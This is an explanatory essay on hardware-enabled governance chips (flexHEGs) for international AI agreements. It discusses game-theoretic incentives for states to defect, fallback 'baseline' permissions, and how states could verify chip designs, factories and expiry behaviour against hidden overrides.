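How quickly A could gain an advantage depends on the flaw. If A had to open each chip by hand, it would free only a few at a time and might get caught. A flaw in the software or firmware could let it free many at once. Aarne and Petrie find such a flaw hard to rule out, and think the possibility might discourage states from signing an agreement with enforced rules.

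A baseline would let B and C keep running the AI models they already had, which might help them defend their computer networks or design replacement chips. Aarne and Petrie do not apply their model to baselines, but it can illustrate what this might be worth, using some new, invented numbers. With *U*(W) still at 1.5 and *P*(doom) at 0.1, if lockdown gives the escaping state a 0.9 chance of winning, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215, more than keeping to the agreement. If a baseline lowers that chance to 0.7, defecting is worth 0.945, slightly less than keeping to the agreement.

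A small baseline might not lower A's chance of winning enough to change its decision. If the largest training runs decide the race, B and C would fall behind almost as fast with chatbots as without them. At a 0.85 chance of winning, defecting would still be worth about 1.15 to A. The baseline has to bring the chance below 0.74, which would require letting B and C do work that matters in the race. But a baseline that let them compete at the frontier would also permit much of what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

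The baseline would also protect A. Suppose A had freed only a tenth of its chips when the others found out and refused to renew its rules. Under lockdown, A would lose the other nine-tenths. With a baseline, those chips would still run A's ordinary services, so A would lose less by cheating.

One alternative is to let B and C lift the limits on their own chips without A's signature. A could then no longer hold them back, but any two approvers could lift their own limits by falsely accusing the third. With a binding commitment, which ends on a fixed date, no accusation is needed. The owner's chips become unrestricted when it expires, so A could not keep its rivals restricted past that date by refusing to cooperate, though it could keep its advantage until then.

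### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie say that the model is very simple, though they expect its basic conclusions to hold in more realistic versions. They think one of its most important weaknesses is how it treats losing. A government would probably rather live under a rival's domination than see everyone killed by AI, so losing should be worth more than 0. This makes defecting more attractive. In the illustration with a baseline, defecting would be the better choice once losing was worth more than about 0.2. The baseline's apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on valuing losing at 0, which Aarne and Petrie consider unrealistic.

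They also assume that the agreement collapses after any detected violation. In practice, a state might refuse one inspection, or study ways of breaking into flexHEGs without using them, and its rival would have to decide how seriously to take this. A baseline might help, because states could let a ruleset lapse during a dispute without shutting down their economies. But the lapse would not restore trust by itself. If inspectors found one secret data centre, other states would wonder how many more there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the guilty state could accept more intrusive inspections for a while.

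Another weakness of the model is that it doesn't account for a state with an overwhelming lead slowing down and taking more care, which would reduce the danger. In the model, a high enough *P*(doom) makes defecting unattractive even to a state that is certain to win, so the stability of very weak agreements is somewhat overstated. Aarne and Petrie do not think this matters much for the agreements that interest them most.

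### Would verification alone be more stable?

In the model, Aarne and Petrie's case for verification alone depends on *P*(W|D), the defector's chance of winning. That chance stays fairly close to 0.5 because a cheated state can respond at once. At 0.55, for example, defecting would be worth only about 0.74 with the same values of *U*(W) and *P*(doom).

The agreement could unravel suddenly, because all the states would have large numbers of chips that they could immediately use for whatever it had discouraged, such as unsafe training. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could lead to an extremely fast and dangerous race. Fear of such a race would discourage cheating, since a higher probability of catastrophe lowers the value of defecting. But if a state cheated anyway, the consequences would be worse than under rules that slowed everyone down.

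Distrust makes the difference between the two systems larger. The basic calculation assumes that each state expects the other to cooperate. If both defect at once, with even chances of winning, each gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. A state that keeps to the agreement while its rival defects gets less, because the rival has a head start. A state can compare these outcomes to work out how likely its rival must be to defect before it should defect too. The table uses the invented chances of winning from above.

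| Arrangement | Chance of winning after defecting first | Value of defecting if the rival cooperates | Probability of the rival defecting above which a state should defect too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced rules with lockdown | 0.90 | 1.215 | It should defect in any case |
| Enforced rules with a small baseline | 0.85 | 1.15 | It should defect in any case |
| Enforced rules with a more useful baseline | 0.70 | 0.945 | 17% |
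| Verification only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 79% |

Even the more useful baseline would keep the agreement together only while each state thought the other was fairly unlikely to cheat. Two governments that argue over secret switches in ordinary chips might easily believe there was a 17% chance of cheating. With verification, the agreement could survive much more suspicion, as long as violations were detected quickly.

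Recent criticism from arms-control research concerns that last condition. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. It draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to a rival. Missiles in fixed silos are fairly easy to count from a distance, but a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look inside. A large AI cluster falls between the two, because its buildings and power supply are visible but the same chips may do commercial, military and intelligence work.

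FlexHEGs are meant to solve this by releasing only a verdict. But a long series of verdicts could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images and job advertisements, and store it to analyse again later with better AI. The article therefore proposes "filterability", which means that the owner should be able to verify what monitors collect, keep and disclose. According to the article, nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined state.

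A baseline could help a little with this problem. Suppose the owner of 16,000 chips locked the 4,000 that run chatbots to clusters of 16 for six months. For those 4,000, the owner would only have to prove that the lock was on, without revealing what the chips were computing. The owner would still have to account in full for the work of the other 12,000. But the arrangement would show rivals how the owner had divided its chips between small and large jobs, and the small clusters would still need a tight bandwidth cap.

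The article's more basic objection is that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The calculation for the leading state also illustrates this. A state that believes its lead in AI will give it a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to let a rival monitor it, however little the monitoring reveals. A promise that its chatbots would keep running if the talks failed would hardly change its mind, because it could keep them running by staying out.

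## How could states check that the baseline works and cannot be removed?

A state that accepted these chips would rely on code inside a sealed device that a rival may have designed. The promise would reassure that state only if it could check four things:

1. The baseline in the chip is the one the states published.
2. No hidden command can override it.
3. The chip really falls back on it when the rules expire.
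4. Chips that leave the factory in later years contain it too.

A chip's owner wants to check what somebody else put in the chip, whereas most research on AI verification concerns how other states can check what the owner is doing. The owner's task is easier in one respect, because it has the chip and can examine it in a laboratory. But both sides have to trust the same device. The owner fears a baseline that permits too little, and its rivals fear one that permits too much. A safeguard against either can make the other more likely.

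### Designs that rivals could trust

Aarne and Petrie write that states could get a design they trust by scrutinising an existing one, designing a new one together, or having rival blocs make duplicate components.

Scrutinising an existing design seems quickest, but companies build commercial security features for lower-stakes uses, rush them to market, and tie them to other proprietary systems. Open-source designs avoid many of these problems. Reviewers could still miss a subtle weakness that someone planted at the design stage. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

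In a joint design, participants have to justify every choice to others who distrust them, so a choice with no good technical reason stands out. This makes it harder to plant a weakness, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could still steer the design towards a physical flaw it knows how to exploit, and that such flaws may be very difficult to guard against with confidence.

Aarne and Petrie think existing open designs could be used for the firmware and the processor's logical design, since reviewers can check these even if somebody else wrote them. Physical defences are harder to verify, so the states would probably need to design the enclosure together. The baseline code can be treated like the firmware. The states could write it together, using existing open projects for tasks such as checking signatures, and review it for longer than ordinary firmware because they could not force a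 repair later.

Duplicate components would suit two blocs that cannot work together. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, all traffic would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A third country could trust the result as long as it did not expect the blocs to collude.

This works well for blocking forbidden jobs but badly for a baseline, because either bloc could shut down the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne note this risk of sabotage, and their version with three processors and a majority vote handles it better.

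| Arrangement | Dishonest processors needed to block a permitted job | Dishonest processors needed to allow a forbidden job |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two is enough | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three must agree | 2 | 2 |

The majority vote needs a third manufacturer that neither bloc controls.

For the enclosure, the blocs could put one casing inside another, or each could make the casings for the other's chips. A bloc that makes its rival's casings has good reason to make them strong. But if the casing can destroy the chip when it detects tampering, the rival has to make sure that nothing else can trigger the destruction. Aarne and Petrie reject a similar swap for the guarantee processor because one bloc could plant a flaw that lets it restrict the other's chips.

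### Comparing the chip with the published design

The simplest check is to request an attestation of the chip's firmware. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware might report that it is the genuine version. The paper suggests physically scanning the memory that holds the first code the device runs. A permanent baseline would probably be stored in similar memory, so a laboratory could read it from a sample chip and compare it with the published code, though this would normally destroy the chip.

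The laboratory also has to check the circuits. It removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the claimed layout. It then checks that this layout matches the logical design the reviewers approved. Chip companies already use such methods to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory could save time by stripping each of 100 copies down to a different layer. Baker and colleagues still list comparing a scanned layout with a logical design as an open research problem.

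Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, because its regular structure makes unexpected additions easier to spot during inspection. A permanent baseline would need some way to lock the chip's configuration.

A manufacturer could override the baseline without hiding anything in the circuits. It normally keeps a key for signing firmware updates, and could use that key to install firmware that ignores the baseline, regardless of how the approvers voted. Baker and colleagues conclude that when the designer is untrusted, the other parties need a secure way to revoke its key.

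Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage that begins on a signal or a timer, or that introduces occasional errors. An owner can make a signal harder to deliver by isolating its data centre and examining every file that enters, but this does not stop a timer. Dalrymple wanted all the security functions to work in a data centre isolated in this way. A data diode that prevents the owner's secrets from leaving would still let a shutdown command enter.

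Even a perfect guarantee processor can only ensure that it does not block a job itself, not that the AI chip will run it. The processor controls the traffic in and out of the chip, which is enough to restrict an owner but does not help an owner who fears that the AI chip itself will stop. A suspicious importer, such as China in the H20 dispute, would therefore want to inspect the AI chip too, but that chip is far more complicated than the guarantee processor and usually proprietary.

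### Watching the factory

The factory could still make something other than the approved design, so Aarne and Petrie propose several overlapping checks on production. The machines that make guarantee processors could be restricted to the approved design unless an international body authorised another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, with each one sent to a randomly chosen testing site. Representatives of each major bloc would watch the factory in person and through cameras. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the whole procedure and rewarding outsiders, including intelligence agencies, for defeating it.

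They would also assign finished chips to buyers at random. This is especially important for a baseline, because a supplier that wanted power over one country would prefer to alter only that country's chips. Suppose a supplier hides an override in 40,000 of the 4 million chips made in a year, and the target country buys 40,000 chips. With random assignment, the country would receive only about 400 altered chips, and using the override would shut down about 1% of every buyer's chips. To threaten half of the target's chips, the supplier would have to alter half the world's production, and inspectors would then find the override within a few scans.

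Random allocation works only when many countries buy the same product. If a company makes a special model for one country, it knows where those chips will go.

### How many chips to take apart

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, such as one in 1,000. If inspectors choose each chip with probability *p*, and *n* chips are compromised, the chance that they examine at least one of those is

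1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but their footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, which is about 37%.

Examining a compromised chip may not reveal the flaw. Aarne and Petrie would reserve the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, for some of the sampled chips. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000 and fully image one in ten of those, they fully image one chip in 10,000.

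| Compromised chips | Chance of imaging at least one, if inspectors image 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they image 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Sampling therefore protects an owner against a shutdown better than it protects rivals against cheating. A hidden override for shutting down chips is of little use unless it affects many of them. But a state trying to break the limit on cluster size in the earlier example would need only one compromised chip in each of 750 clusters. If inspectors sampled one chip in 1,000, they would have a 53% chance of examining at least one of the compromised chips. Someone trying to extract a secret model might need only one compromised device.

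If the flaw is in the design, every chip has it, so the sampling rate hardly matters. One sufficiently good examination would find the flaw, but poor examinations might miss it even if they covered thousands of chips.

The cost of inspecting chips destructively looks bearable. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Destroying one in every 1,000 of them, at $30,000 each, would cost about $120 million, plus the cost of the laboratory work. Small countries could share a laboratory, but they would have to trust its staff.

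A laboratory that learns to take these devices apart may also learn to attack them. Aarne and Petrie accept this risk and would give randomly chosen devices to security researchers. They argue that the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent reviewers.

### Letting sample chips expire

Aarne and Petrie would test how sampled devices behave and whether they disable themselves after tampering, but they do not describe a test of the return to the baseline. With the earlier example of a 16-chip limit and a 90-day ruleset, a test could go like this:

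1. Observers from each bloc randomly choose 48 chips from working data centres. The operator installs no further updates on them.
2. When the ruleset expires, the observers run jobs that the baseline should allow, such as a chatbot on 16 chips.
3. They try jobs that it should refuse, such as a cluster of 17, or two clusters that exchange data faster than the bandwidth cap.
4. The approvers all sign an update that orders the chips to delete the baseline. The observers install it and check that the permitted jobs still run.
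5. The operator installs the current ruleset and checks that the larger jobs work again.

If the deletion order worked, the approvers would have a signed file that could remove the baseline from any chip. The order should therefore name the 48 devices, so that other chips reject it.

Such a test would be good at finding honest mistakes, such as a clock that runs slow or chips that cannot form a cluster without the public key of a replacement device. If 1% of chips had a fault of this kind, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips would all pass is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean result from 300 chips would be fairly strong evidence that at least 99% of all the chips work.

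Deliberate cheating is harder to catch. Petrie and Aarne recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. A chip could do something similar if it could detect that it was being tested. If the approvers signed a special one-day ruleset to save the observers a three-month wait, the chip could easily detect the test, so the test should use an ordinary ruleset and the full wait. States could also let a random 1% of their chips lapse every quarter and keep using them for customers. Those chips could not easily distinguish this from a real breakdown in talks.

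An expiry test cannot rule out a hidden override, because a supplier saving one for a war would not use it while observers were watching. States would have to find it through the design review and the scans. The supplier does have a reason to hold back, since an override might work only once. After that, every other buyer would search its own chips and look for another supplier. This might deter a supplier from shutting down chips over a trade dispute, but probably not at the start of a war.

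Detecting timers would take a longer test. If the states left some of the earliest chips on the baseline for years, a timer that started at expiry would shut those chips down before most others, but a timer set to a calendar date would shut down all the chips at once.

### Why each new chip reopens the question

A baseline survives a change of rules only on chips that already have it. A state that makes its own chips could leave out flexHEG, or include the guarantee processor with a smaller baseline or none at all.

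The old promise would then quickly matter less, even if nobody broke it. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip lacked the baseline, chips with it would provide at most 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

A new chip that includes the baseline still needs checking, because inspectors can't use pictures of the old chip to verify a new layout. Designers could reduce the work by keeping the guarantee processor as a separate component. Petrie and Aarne expect that a processor on the main data path may need upgrades as AI chips get faster. Designers could replace the encryption hardware while leaving the part that applies the baseline unchanged. Inspectors would still have to check that the reused part was properly connected. Baker and colleagues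 warn that a trusted security component could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores.

States could agree that every new chip would carry a baseline at least as generous as the previous chip's, but the chips already sold could not enforce this promise. If chipmaking machines needed an international body's authorisation for each new design, the body's members could refuse any design without a baseline, though they could also delay a better chip for unrelated reasons. An importer could refuse to buy chips without a baseline, but only if it had another supplier or could manage with its old chips.

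### Recent evidence

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to resist "even highly-motivated nation states", but products now on sale probably don't meet that standard. This is mainly a problem for states other than the importer. An importer that fears a shutdown already controls its own chips, and the enclosure is there largely to stop it from tampering with them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey from MIRI, identifies the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure as key difficulties for flexHEGs. It rates seals, cameras and other measures that reveal tampering without preventing it as highly feasible within one to five years. These measures work only while somebody inspects the chips. A state that had left the agreement could turn inspectors away while its chips kept running under the baseline. Its rivals would then have more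 reason to check that the enclosures were intact, but they would no longer have the inspections to rely on.

In a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues call the record of secure hardware "mixed at best". Researchers, some with very small budgets, have repeatedly defeated security features in leading companies' products, though some products have improved. Baker and colleagues think features built into AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws without a major effort to secure them. They expect fewer difficulties with separate devices, including flexHEGs, because designers can put security ahead of speed.

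They conclude that states could eventually verify large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. Three are technical, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They expect that people will still be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, and say that little or no work was being done on most of the specific research problems in early 2025. Whistleblowers could help sooner, including in checking a baseline. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing said that changing an existing chip design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A company that added a secret override would have to keep a fair number of engineers quiet.

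In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. By their account, a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, a register of chip locations, production tracking and factory inspections. Six of the eight would track chip production, but only three would inspect the factories, where a state could best check whether new chips still had the baseline. Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking would work today because so few companies can make advanced chips. They assess only whether it is technically feasible, not whether states would accept it.

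If monitoring fails, the last resort is to cut the power to an entire data centre. A baseline gives no protection against this, because a chip needs electricity to run even the jobs it permits.
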